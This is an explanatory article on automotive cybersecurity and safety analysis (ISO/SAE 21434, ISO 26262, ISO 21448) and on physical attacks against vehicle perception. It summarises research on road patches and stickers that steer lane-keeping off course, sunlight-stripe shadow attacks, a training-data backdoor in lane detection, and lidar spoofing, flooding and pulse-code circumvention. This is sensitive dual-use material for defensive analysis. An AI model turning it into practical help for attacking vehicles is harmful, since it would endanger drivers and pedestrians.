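# Physical attacks on vehicle perception and the asset-and-interface model of cybersecurity analysis

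## How vehicle security and safety analyses trace a cause of harm

Physical attacks on vehicle perception are deliberate changes to what a car's sensors receive. Paint on the road, an altered sign or a beam of light can lead an automated driving function to misjudge its surroundings, even though nobody has touched the car's software, cryptographic keys or networks. Car makers look for possible attacks with a cybersecurity analysis, which identifies the things of value in the vehicle's electronics (assets) and the openings through which an attacker could reach them (interfaces). They look for possible accidents with separate safety analyses, which assume that nobody intends harm.

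According to *A Hardware Based Solution for Freshness of Secure Onboard Communication in Vehicles* (2019), a modern car has more than 50 electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that run everything from the engine to the infotainment screen. They exchange messages over shared wiring, often a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. A brake may act on a message that began several computers away, so security and safety analysts who want to know why a car might brake wrongly both have to follow the chain of messages back to its start.

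### The vocabulary of ISO/SAE 21434

Security analysts take their terms from *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization and the engineers' association SAE International. The industry mostly calls it ISO/SAE 21434. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the working group, expected work on the second edition to begin in 2026 and last more than three years, with no change in scope or structure. The 2021 definitions therefore look safe to build on for now.

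The unit of analysis is the *item*, a component or set of components that implements a function at the vehicle level. Braking is one of the standard's examples, and the braking item comprises all the electronics and software involved. The analyst draws a boundary around the item and marks its *interfaces*, the points where it exchanges data or signals with something outside. The standard's list of definitions has no entry for "interface", although its scope clause covers the interfaces of a vehicle's electronic systems.

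An *asset* is an object that has value or contributes to value. It has one or more *cybersecurity properties*, which are attributes that can be worth protecting. These are usually confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (it is accessible when needed). The loss of such a property can lead to a *damage scenario*, an adverse consequence that involves the vehicle or one of its functions and affects a road user. Road users include pedestrians, cyclists and the vehicle's owner.

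A *threat scenario* is a potential cause of that loss, such as someone forging braking messages. An *attack path* is the set of deliberate actions that brings the threat scenario about, such as the sequence of steps by which a particular attacker gets into a position to forge those messages. One threat scenario can have many attack paths.

A *weakness* is a defect or characteristic, such as a missing requirement, a design flaw or an outdated cryptographic algorithm, that can lead to undesirable behaviour. It is a *vulnerability* if an attacker can exploit it as part of an attack path. Because the definition of weakness includes characteristics as well as defects, a part can have a weakness and still work exactly as its designers intended.

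These terms all depend on the asset. ISO/SAE define cybersecurity as a condition in which assets have sufficient protection against threat scenarios, and a threat scenario requires an asset with a property that can be compromised. An analyst who leaves something off the list of assets will therefore write no threat scenario for it and have no attack path to rate.

### A forged braking message, step by step

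Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) uses these terms. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) divides it into seven activities: listing the assets, describing the threat scenarios, rating the impact, working out the attack paths, judging how feasible each path is, deriving a risk value and deciding what to do about the risk. The standard specifies what each activity must deliver but leaves the method open, which *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) summarizes as "WHAT, not HOW". That paper illustrates the first steps with a false command to the brakes. To become a complete attack, the command needs a way in, such as the telematics unit. This is the ECU that links the car to outside services over a mobile-phone connection.

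**Assets.** The analyst lists what has value in the preliminary architecture of the braking item. Abouelnaga and Jakobs allow ECUs, sensors, actuators, applications and communication data as assets. Here the asset is the data communication that carries braking requests to the brake ECU. A stranger reading those requests would cause little harm, so confidentiality matters less than integrity. If the requests lose their integrity, the car may brake fully at high speed when nobody has asked it to. The damage scenario is a resulting collision with another vehicle.

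In one threat scenario, an attacker spoofs CAN messages to the brake ECU, which compromises the integrity of the messages and, in turn, of the braking function. The weakness is that ordinary CAN messages carry no proof of who sent them. Analysts find such scenarios through expert discussion or with a checklist. A common checklist is Microsoft's STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

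The analyst rates the damage scenario's safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts, each on four levels from negligible to severe. The safety rating follows criteria from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard. A high-speed collision is rated severe.

**Attack paths.** The attacker first exploits a software vulnerability in the telematics unit over the mobile network. The compromised unit then sends a braking request on the vehicle's internal network. A gateway ECU, which controls traffic between the network's segments, forwards the request to the brake ECU, which applies the brakes. The attacker enters through the telematics unit's mobile connection, outside the braking item, and reaches the item at the brake ECU's connection to the CAN bus. An analyst can find such a path from the top down, by working back from the threat scenario to its possible causes, or from the bottom up,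 by starting with a known vulnerability and tracing what it could lead to.

The attack in the example has precedents. Critics of the first experiments with injected CAN messages objected that an attacker would need physical access to the car. Academic researchers answered this objection in 2011 by showing that an attacker could take control of a car remotely, over cellular radio among other means. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, later took remote control of some physical functions of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. SecurityWeek reported that they could kill the engine and disable the brakes, and that the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles to update the software. Their attack disabled the brakes, while the one in the example applies them, but both follow the same general route from a wireless connection to the vehicle's internal messages.

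Each attack path gets a feasibility rating of high, medium, low or very low, according to how easily someone could carry it out. An annex to the standard offers three ways to set the rating. The analyst can add up points for the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment; apply a formula from software vulnerability scoring; or consider only how remotely the attacker can work. Where several paths lead to one threat scenario, the analyst can take the highest rating among them.

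**Risk value.** Impact and feasibility together give a whole number from 1 to 5. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, reproduce the standard's example matrix:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
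| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard's worked example is a headlamp system, and one attack in it closely resembles the forged braking message. An attacker compromises the navigation ECU over Bluetooth, the gateway forwards the false signals, the headlamp goes out at night, and the car hits an object such as a tree. That path has medium feasibility and severe impact, so its risk value is 4. If the braking path also has medium feasibility, its risk value is 4 too. But the value depends on the scoring method, and Marques and colleagues got a 3 for the headlamp attack with their own method, which draws on a public catalogue of attack patterns.

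**Treatment.** The manufacturer can avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. Avoiding it might mean removing the route from the telematics unit to the brakes. Sharing it usually means a contract or insurance. If the manufacturer shares the risk, or retains it based on assumptions, it records the reasons in a *cybersecurity claim*. For the forged message, the natural choice is to reduce the risk with a *cybersecurity control*, the standard's term for a measure that modifies risk.

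The control is message authentication. The sender and receiver share a secret key *K*. For each message *m*, the sender takes a freshness value *f*, such as a counter that goes up every time, and computes a short message authentication code (MAC), *t* = MAC(*K*, *m*, *f*). The brake ECU does the same computation and rejects the message if the codes differ. The compromised telematics unit does not have the key for braking requests, so it cannot produce a valid code. Replaying a recorded genuine request also fails, because its freshness value will be out of date. The industry's usual version is in the *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* from AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises vehicle software.

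The analyst rates the path again with the control in place. The collision would be as bad as before, so the rating can only move left along the top row of the matrix, from 4 to 3 or 2, but not to 1. The lower rating also depends on two conditions that Breier and Hou specify: each ECU must keep its keys confidential, and nobody may be able to bypass its decisions about which software to start or install.

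Authentication lets a receiver check where a message came from, whether it was changed on the way and whether it is fresh. If the legitimate sender computes a wrong braking request, the request will still carry a valid authentication code, and the brake ECU will accept it and brake.

### Harm without an attacker

A legitimate sender can malfunction because something in it has broken. Functional safety addresses such failures, and ISO 26262 defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Its counterpart to the TARA is the hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. The analyst starts with vehicle-level hazards, such as full braking that nobody requested. For each situation in which a hazard might occur, the analyst assesses how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver or others could still prevent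 the harm. These assessments determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding, and a safety goal, perhaps that the car shall not brake fully without a valid request. The rest of the ISO 26262 series deals with the random hardware failures and systematic failures that could violate such a goal.

The HARA therefore also includes the unintended braking that the TARA traced to an attacker, but traces it to a corrupted memory cell or a programming error. Protection against one cause does not protect against the other. Many safety-critical ECUs use lockstep processors, which run the same program twice and compare the results. Breier and Hou cite lockstep chips certified for level D that were still susceptible to faults induced by an attacker.

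A car can also behave dangerously without any fault. Suppose a car whose automatic emergency braking relies on a camera is driving west in the evening, with the sun just above the road, and another car has stopped ahead. Glare washes out the part of the image where the stopped car is, so the detection software finds nothing and the brakes stay off. The camera still meets its specification, and the software runs as written. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) lists direct sunlight on a camera and "ghosts" in radar measurements among the sensor limitations that can lead to unsafe behaviour without a malfunction.

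A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazardous behaviour that stems from *functional insufficiencies*, which can be insufficiencies of performance or of specification. In the low-sun example, the inability to pick out a car against glare is a performance insufficiency, a technical limit of the camera and its software. There may also be an insufficiency of specification if nobody wrote down what the function should do when the camera cannot see.

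The insufficiency is present all day but does no harm at noon. It leads to hazardous behaviour only under a *triggering condition*, a specific condition of the driving scenario, which here is a low sun straight ahead with a stopped car in the glare. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives another example, a cruise control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The system works as intended in a scenario without a triggering condition, but on a bend with a slower vehicle ahead, it detects that vehicle late.

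The ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it. When a camera fails in low sun, the intended function is itself the problem. ISO acknowledges that such functional insufficiencies can be read as systematic faults, but distinguishes them for this reason. The remedies therefore differ. Engineers might add a radar that the sun does not dazzle, restrict the function when glare is strong, or hand control back to the driver. They also have to look for triggering conditions that nobody has thought of yet, and ISO 21448 devotes a separate clause to evaluating unknown scenarios.

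### Assurance cases

Each of these analyses produces ratings, requirements and test reports. An *assurance case* organizes them into an argument that sets out the manufacturer's claims about the system, the reasoning for those claims, and the supporting evidence. Safety engineers have written such cases for many years. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) explains that ISO 26262 requires a safety case and that ISO/SAE 21434 now requires a similar case for security. This *cybersecurity case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are not unreasonable.

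Engineers usually draw these arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations. The authoritative definition of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is ACWG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the work of a volunteer group on assurance cases. The other notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), comes from the British consultancy Adelard. A small piece of the case for the braking item needs four nodes, each supporting the one above it:

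| What the node contains | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Forged braking requests pose no unreasonable risk | Goal | Claim |
| Argue over every attack path that the TARA found | Strategy | Argument |
| The brake ECU rejects forged requests that arrive through the telematics unit | Goal | Claim |
| Report of a penetration test in which testers sent such requests | Solution | Evidence |

A goal or claim is a statement that is either true or false. The strategy or argument explains how the lower claims support the upper one, and a full case would have a lower claim for every path. GSN also has nodes beside the main line of argument. A context node might define "unreasonable", a justification gives a reason for a choice, and an assumption is a statement the writer deliberately leaves unsupported. "The keys stay secret" would be an assumption in this case, unless someone supplies evidence for it.

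A reader who doubts the argument can attach a *defeater*, a stated reason why some part of it might be false. According to fortiss, a German research institute that has published a machine-readable version of GSN, a defeater can challenge any element, including a goal, strategy, solution or assumption. Breier and Hou's work suggests one for the braking case. An analyst could buy a brake ECU of the same type on the parts market and work on it in a laboratory until they extract the key. If every car of the model shares that key, the assumption fails for all of them. Another defeater could challenge the strategy because it covers only the attack paths that the TARA found.

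### Attacks through the scene

If a person aims a strong lamp at the camera, the detection software misses the stopped car for the same reason it did in the low sun, but this time somebody intended the failure. A *physical perception attack* is a deliberate change to the scene, or to the light, sound or radio energy reaching a sensor, that makes a vehicle misperceive its surroundings and does not require access to its electronics.

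The standard's headlamp example shows how similar a physical attack on perception can be to a network attack. The headlamp system switches from high to low beam when its camera detects an approaching vehicle. In one damage scenario that Marques and colleagues take from the standard, the headlamp stays on low beam throughout a drive at night. The asset is the data communication about approaching cars, the property is its availability, and the attacker floods the network with messages. Someone with a suitable decoy light might also keep the headlamp on low beam. The camera's message would then arrive on time and unaltered, with a valid authentication code if the system used them, but it would indicate a car that is not there.

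A security analyst doing the TARA would have to decide whether the view in front of the camera is an asset and whether the lens is an interface. A SOTIF analyst listing triggering conditions would have to decide whether to include those that a person creates on purpose. These decisions determine whether either analysis covers the decoy light, or whether each analyst has grounds to leave it to the other.

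## Altered road markings against lane keeping

An attacker who changes only the road surface never comes near the car, so lane keeping is a good test of what counts as an asset. Lane keeping depends heavily on one sensor, the front camera. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design of automated lane centring, a form of lane keeping that steers continuously. A neural network finds the lane lines in the camera's image. A controller plots a path midway between them and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. The steering system then turns the wheel, by no more than a fixed amount at each step. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

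### Stickers at an intersection

When Sato and colleagues began their work, they knew of only one earlier attack on a production lane-centring system, by Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent. The lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot software from 2018. The researchers used full control of their own car's Autopilot computer to study the lane software, but their attack requires no access to the target car.

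The researchers first tried to make a lane line disappear. Patches around a real line removed it from the car's display, but a driver would have noticed the patches. The researchers concluded that the lane detection was robust against this kind of attack, perhaps because Tesla had trained it on many broken and half-hidden lines. They then wondered whether a network so good at completing damaged lines would also detect a line that did not exist.

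The researchers put a few small stickers on the ground in an intersection, and the car's software interpreted them as a continuation of the right-hand lane line. With Autosteer on, the car followed the stickers, treated the real left line on the far side as its right line, and drove into the oncoming lane.

Tencent Keen Security Lab describes one scene and gives no number of trials, so its test shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Sato and colleagues also object that the lab placed the stickers where there were no lane lines, a condition lane centring is not designed for. The lab attributed the result to a "design weakness", because the car steered by camera-based lane recognition alone and did not check whether a line led into oncoming traffic. The lab published Tesla's feedback alongside its findings. Members of the lab later worked with academic partners on *Too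 Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021), which studied lane detection in a real vehicle in more depth.

### A patch that looks like a repair

Sato and colleagues designed an attack on lane centring for roads with proper lane lines. Their attacker buys or rents the same car model, learns in full how its lane software works, and records a drive along the target road. The attacker later poses as a road worker and lays down a printed patch that looks like a stained asphalt repair.

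The attack succeeds if the car leaves its lane within 2.5 seconds, the time the researchers estimate an attentive driver needs to react. For typical American cars and lanes, that requires a sideways drift of 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road.

The steering in the test system could change by only 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, so a single misread frame moves a car at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch therefore has to work over many consecutive frames, while the car's drift keeps changing the camera's view. To account for this, the researchers simulated the car's movement as they designed the patch, and searched for a pattern that would bend the computed path over the whole sequence. They allowed only grey stains dimmer than the lane paint, and redrew the real lane lines wherever the patch covered them.

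Their target was OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can add to many ordinary cars. None of their four tests combined a patch on a real road with a moving car:

| Test | Form of the patch | Form of the car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Drawn into real camera footage | Computed trajectory | Left the lane in 78 to 80 of 80 scenarios, after about 0.9 seconds on average |
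| Miniature road, 1:12 scale | Printed on paper | Real OpenPilot camera on a tripod | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, against 0.9° to the right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | Placed in the virtual scene | Virtual car running OpenPilot | Hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run |
| Toyota Camry on a dead-end road | None: researchers injected its effect into the software as false lane data | Real car at about 28 mph | Hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs, against 0 of 10 without the false data |

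The 80 scenarios came from 40 ten-second clips of driving in California, each attacked once to steer the car left and once to steer it right. The patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, and the one in the simulator was 70 metres long. The Camry's lane departure warning relied on the same lane detection as lane keeping and gave no alarm. Its forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never engaged.

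The attack's success depends heavily on the pattern. In a patch area 12 metres long, the optimised stains succeeded in 66% of scenarios, while the best straight white line found for the same area succeeded in 2.5%. Short fake lines like the Tesla stickers therefore had little effect on OpenPilot where real lane lines were present.

Drivers would probably not have intervened. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 15% said they would take over on seeing either of the two subtler versions of the patch, about the same as for a clean repair. When the researchers filtered the camera image gently enough to leave normal driving intact, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. They could not test whether cars from Tesla or General Motors are vulnerable to the same patch, because only OpenPilot's code was open.

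### Attacks on newer systems

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised 2026) adds the missing test with a real scene and a moving car. A canopy with two slots stands on private land beside the road, and sunlight through the slots casts two bright stripes onto the shaded asphalt, so the attacker never has to touch the road. In simulation, one stripe was not enough because OpenPilot relied on the kerb or the painted line instead, but two stripes formed a complete false lane.

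In a closed area, a Honda Civic running OpenPilot followed such stripes out of its painted lane and into cardboard barriers. The lane was 1.6 metres wide, less than half the 3.6 metres that Sato and colleagues give for a standard highway lane. The test is good evidence that the effect occurs in real sunlight with a real camera, but weaker evidence of how far a car would stray on an ordinary road.

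Other researchers have attacked different parts of perception. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) presents posters that resemble ordinary road texture and cause camera-based detectors to report objects that do not exist. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes roadside attacks on software that maps the road while the car drives.

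Many recent research systems also have no separate lane-finding step. They use end-to-end models, which are networks trained to go from camera images to a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against four such planners. On one recorded drive, a patch optimised to cause collisions succeeded against all four, but no car left the road or went the wrong way. The typical outcome was a frontal collision, so the lane departures of 2020 may not be the main danger for these models. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle ahead displays the patch and adjusts it as they drive. This led simulated cars to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes.

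However, an attack can fool a network without causing a crash. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier finding that attacks which hid objects from the detector more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

### The road patch in a threat analysis

Suppose an analyst is doing a TARA for a lane-keeping item like the one Sato and colleagues attacked. The item consists of the camera, the lane software, the controller and the link to the steering. The ISO/SAE standard allows analysts to consider systems outside the vehicle but excludes them from its scope, so the road is a poor candidate for an asset. Better candidates are the camera images, the lane that the software computes from them, and the steering request.

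The analyst must now decide whether the patch compromises the integrity of any of these. ISO/SAE give integrity as an example of a cybersecurity property but do not define it, so it can be read in two ways.

If integrity means that nobody has altered data after a legitimate component produced it, the attack compromises no asset. The camera accurately recorded the road and the patch, the lane software ran as shipped, and the steering request arrived as sent.

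The perceived lane is an asset because the car steers by it. If integrity is read as accuracy, the perceived lane loses its integrity when it stops matching the real lane. The network's sensitivity to stains is then a weakness as the standard defines it, even though the software runs as designed.

The choice settles every later line of the analysis:

| TARA activity | Tampering reading | Accuracy reading |
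|---|---|---|
| Assets | Images, computed lane and steering request, all unaltered | The perceived lane, now wrong |
| Threat scenario | None | Someone alters the road so that the perceived lane departs from the real one |
| Impact | Severe, but only through other causes such as forged steering requests | Severe: the car hits an oncoming truck |
| Attack path | None | Study the same system, design a patch, lay it on the road |
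| Feasibility | Nothing to rate | Very low to high, depending on the method |
| Risk value | None | 2 to 5 on the standard's example matrix |
| Treatment | None | Reduce the risk, or record why the manufacturer retains it |

### Problems with the tampering reading

The tampering interpretation matches the view of some specialists in 2019. According to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, experts said that the deception fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. A practical argument for that view is that security engineers can protect keys, messages and software but cannot guard every metre of road.

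As a result, the analysis omits the attack. It still includes the collision, because a forged steering request could also cause it, but it doesn't list the road as a cause. Without an attack path, the "design weakness" in the Tesla could never become a vulnerability that the security team had to rate.

Tencent Keen Security Lab also carried out a conventional attack on the same car. The researchers broke into the Autopilot computer remotely, injected code into the service that sends steering messages, and steered the car with a gamepad. Tesla later fixed the underlying flaw in a software update. An analyst could fill in every line of a TARA for this attack, but none for the stickers that sent the car into the oncoming lane.

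The Camry test makes the split between the two readings look even stranger. Sato and colleagues injected false lane data into the software that reproduced the effect of a patch in their simulator, which compromised an asset on either reading. If a patch on the road had given the controller the same false lane, it would not count as a compromise on the tampering reading.

### Problems with the accuracy reading

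The standard's wording allows the accuracy reading. ISO/SAE give only examples of cybersecurity properties, so an analyst who thinks "integrity" is the wrong word could list accuracy as a separate property. Some published analyses treat perception outputs as assets.

This reading is too broad, because it covers far more than attacks. In *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran OpenPilot in a simulator past tyre marks, road repairs, shadows and reflections that no attacker had made. They used the 2020 criterion of a 0.285-metre drift within 2.5 seconds. Road damage met it in 92% of frames, and in one case with tyre marks the car hit a wall. One of their shadow cases is an unintended counterpart to the slotted canopy, in which a roadside rail lets through bright lines of sunlight that resemble lane markings.

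In all these cases the perceived lane is wrong, so it has lost its integrity if integrity means accuracy. Only intent separates the attack from the worn or dirty road. Under ISO/SAE, an attack path consists of deliberate actions, and the analysis explores what actors "with malicious intent" might do. A tyre mark therefore has no attack path and falls outside the TARA, but an identical mark belongs in it if someone painted it to mislead cars. SOTIF analysts can treat the tyre mark as a triggering condition. An investigator with only the car's data could not tell the two marks apart. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, class such attacks as both a security risk and a matter related to SOTIF.

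Intent arguably separates security from safety everywhere, since an attacker and a failing memory cell can both corrupt a braking request. But a forged request usually also comes from the wrong sender, which the receiver can check. A malicious stain on the road reaches the software through the same lens and as the same kind of light as an accidental one, so there is no sender to check.

Intent still matters because an attacker searches for the worst case. Optimising the pattern accounted for the entire gap between 66% and 2.5% in the 12-metre test, and in *Off the Rails* a patch with a random texture caused no systematic harm. A safety analyst can ask how often a misleading mark will turn up on the road. That frequency is a poor guide to an attack, because the attacker chooses the road, the hour and the pattern. A better measure is how easy the attack is to carry out. This is a good reason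 to keep the attack in a TARA even when it affects the car in the same way as a tyre mark.

The two readings sometimes lead to the same conclusion about an object on the road. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes an attacker who poisons training images so that the trained network misplaces the lane when traffic cones appear. The network did so in 57% of 100 images from closed-road tests. The cones are ordinary, but the attacker has altered the training data, so an asset has lost its integrity in the tampering sense too.

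The perceived lane is also becoming harder to locate in the system. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes the current production model of OpenPilot, in which a network processes the camera images and a trained "plan head" produces the path to drive. An analyst could list the planned path as the asset instead. A lane estimate is accurate if it matches the paint, but several paths may be acceptable on the same stretch of road, so the analyst would first have to specify which ones count as wrong.

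### Why message authentication does not help

The accuracy reading lets the analysis cover the patch up to the treatment line, but the control that worked for the forged braking message fails there. The patch changes the road, and the software computes its steering request from the changed road. The legitimate sender attaches a valid code to that request, so the steering ECU accepts it and turns the wheel.

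To catch the attack, the ECU would have to compare *m*(*s′*) with *m*(*s*), but no component in the car ever computed *m*(*s*), because the camera never captured the road without the patch. Authenticating the camera images as well would check the data earlier but still miss the attack, because light from the asphalt carries no authentication code. A message authentication code might also have failed in the gamepad attack if the compromised computer held the key, but there engineers could at least keep foreign software off the computer, which would not stop the patch because it introduces none.

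Useful controls have to compare the perceived lane with other information. Sato and colleagues suggest lidar, which measures distance with laser light and can detect lane paint by its reflection, or a detailed map made in advance. They considered the map more feasible for ordinary cars, although an error in the car's estimated position can also cause a mismatch. A map the car builds from its own cameras would be a weaker check, because the patch could distort that map too. Tracking lanes over many frames prevented 58.5% to 68% of the false lanes in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*.

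All of these measures could qualify as cybersecurity controls. They could also catch some misleading tyre marks, so a safety team could specify them without considering an attacker.

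## Laser light and sound aimed at sensors

The road patch deceived the lane-keeping system by altering the scene in front of the camera. An attacker can also send laser light or sound directly into a sensor. In *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) call the first kind of attack on perception indirect and the second direct.

Direct attacks differ in how the signal enters the sensor. A lidar's aperture is designed to let laser light in. A motion sensor measures acceleration or rotation and should not respond to sound, but sound at the right pitch can shake its moving parts. An analyst listing an item's interfaces can find the lidar's aperture on a drawing, but no drawing shows a path for sound into the motion sensor.

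### False and masking pulses

A lidar fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo. If the echo returns after a time *t*, the reflecting surface is at a distance *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and the factor of two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo from a car 40 metres ahead takes about 267 nanoseconds. The lidar repeats the measurement in thousands of directions to form a point cloud, which software searches for the shapes of cars and people.

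A simple receiver cannot distinguish an attacker's light from the lidar's own. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) explains that the sensor accepts the attacker's signal because it shares a physical channel with the genuine one. If a strong false pulse arrives 133 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point at 20 metres instead of 40. The attacker can change only the point's distance, because the lidar determines direction from where it is aimed. With enough false points in the right pattern, the attacker can imitate a car.

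An attacker can also hide real objects from a lidar. Lidars discard echoes from very close range because those echoes are unreliable. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, placed false echoes inside that range, so the lidar discarded the measurement and missed the real obstacle. The attacker has to know exactly when the lidar will fire, which is easy with older lidars because their firing sequence is constant and often appears in the data sheet.

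An attacker can flood the receiver without this knowledge. The attacker sends pulses at a frequency *f* higher than the lidar's own firing rate, so a false pulse arrives during every measurement. Because the pulse arrives at a random time, the lidar records a point anywhere between zero and *c*/(2*f*) away. The obstacle's points scatter into noise, and the software can't detect a shape in it.

### From a laboratory bench to 60 km/h

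The early attacks placed only about ten false points, while a realistic car directly ahead needs about 2,000. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) could place only about 60, so they searched for small patterns that would trick the detection network into reporting a vehicle. Sun and colleagues placed about 200 a year later, and the removal attack in *You Can't See Me* erased about 4,000. All three teams worked with the same lidar model, the Velodyne VLP-16.

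*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2024, reports tests of nine lidars from several manufacturers at distances of up to 10 metres. With better optics, the team, led by Takami Sato, who also led the road-patch study, made the VLP-16 register more than 6,000 false points, enough to draw a whole car without exploiting any flaw in the detection network. But the VLP-16 was the only model on which they could draw a pattern of their choice. The six newer lidars all varied the timing or form of their pulses, which made the next measurement impossible to predict.

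Flooding still worked on most of them. In one outdoor test, a detector used in Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped detecting five real cars for more than ten seconds. The team then simulated an Apollo car approaching a stationary sedan at 40 km/h. With either of two older Velodyne lidars, or with a newer model that randomises its timing, the car crashed in all ten runs if the attack began 18 metres or more from the sedan. It never crashed with the Hesai XT32, which codes its pulses.

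A bench test does not show whether an attacker could keep a laser aimed at a fast car. Earlier attempts had involved targets moving at no more than 5 km/h. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that finds and tracks a lidar by the infrared light it emits. They aimed it from about 110 metres away at a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, and tried to stop its lidar from detecting a pedestrian standing beside the lane.

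The study gives the attack's success rate and, separately, how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack. Converting both to misses makes them comparable. These are the results at 60 km/h for two newer lidars, the Livox Horizon with randomised timing and the Hesai AT128 with coded pulses:

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: missed under attack | Horizon: missed without attack | AT128: missed under attack | AT128: missed without attack |
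|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The Horizon result is strong because the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously down to about 20 metres, the distance a car at 60 km/h needs to brake, not counting reaction time. The AT128 result is weaker than the headline figure of 100% beyond 40 metres suggests, because between 20 and 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack. The team attributes the drop at close range to its own receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light, but with such a poor baseline the test shows little about the last 30 metres.

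A human drove the car in those runs. In a separate test, the open-source driving software Autoware.ai controlled a small vehicle with an older Velodyne lidar. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable at no more than 5 km/h. When the team instead injected a false wall, the vehicle braked from 15 km/h and stopped in front of it. No test combined high speed, a newer lidar and self-driving software.

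False points can also mislead a car about its own position. Many automated vehicles locate themselves by matching the point cloud against earlier scans or a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacks three common matching methods. Its successor, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), works regardless of the shape of the surroundings but assumes the attacker knows the lidar's scan pattern. The paper names randomised pulses as an effective defence.

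### Pulse coding as a form of authentication

The stain on the road had no sender that the camera could check. A lidar, however, emits the light whose echoes it measures, so it can check whether each echo came from its own pulse. This check is similar to message authentication, which verifies who sent a braking request.

Lidar makers use two methods to counter false pulses. The first varies the moment of firing, so that a false pulse prepared in advance arrives at the wrong time and its point lands at the wrong distance. A timing error of Δ*t* moves the point by *c*Δ*t*/2. Five of the lidars in the nine-lidar study had this feature, and their typical scatter ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres. In the second method, called pulse coding or fingerprinting, the lidar sends two pulses for each measurement, varies the interval between them, and accepts only an echo with the same interval.

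Manufacturers introduced both features to keep neighbouring lidars from disturbing each other. A little variety in the interval is enough for that purpose, but not against an attacker who is deliberately trying to match it. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* gives the chance that a false pair passes the check as roughly min(1, *T*α/*T*A), where *T*α is the lidar's tolerance for errors in the interval and *T*A is the spacing of the attacker's pulses. Once the spacing is smaller than the tolerance, some pair always fits. The attack concentrated its pulses on the moments when the lidar was scanning the target. In stationary tests, it removed 96% of the points in the attacked area on the XT32 and all of them on the AT128. The XT32 had lost only about 2% in the earlier study.

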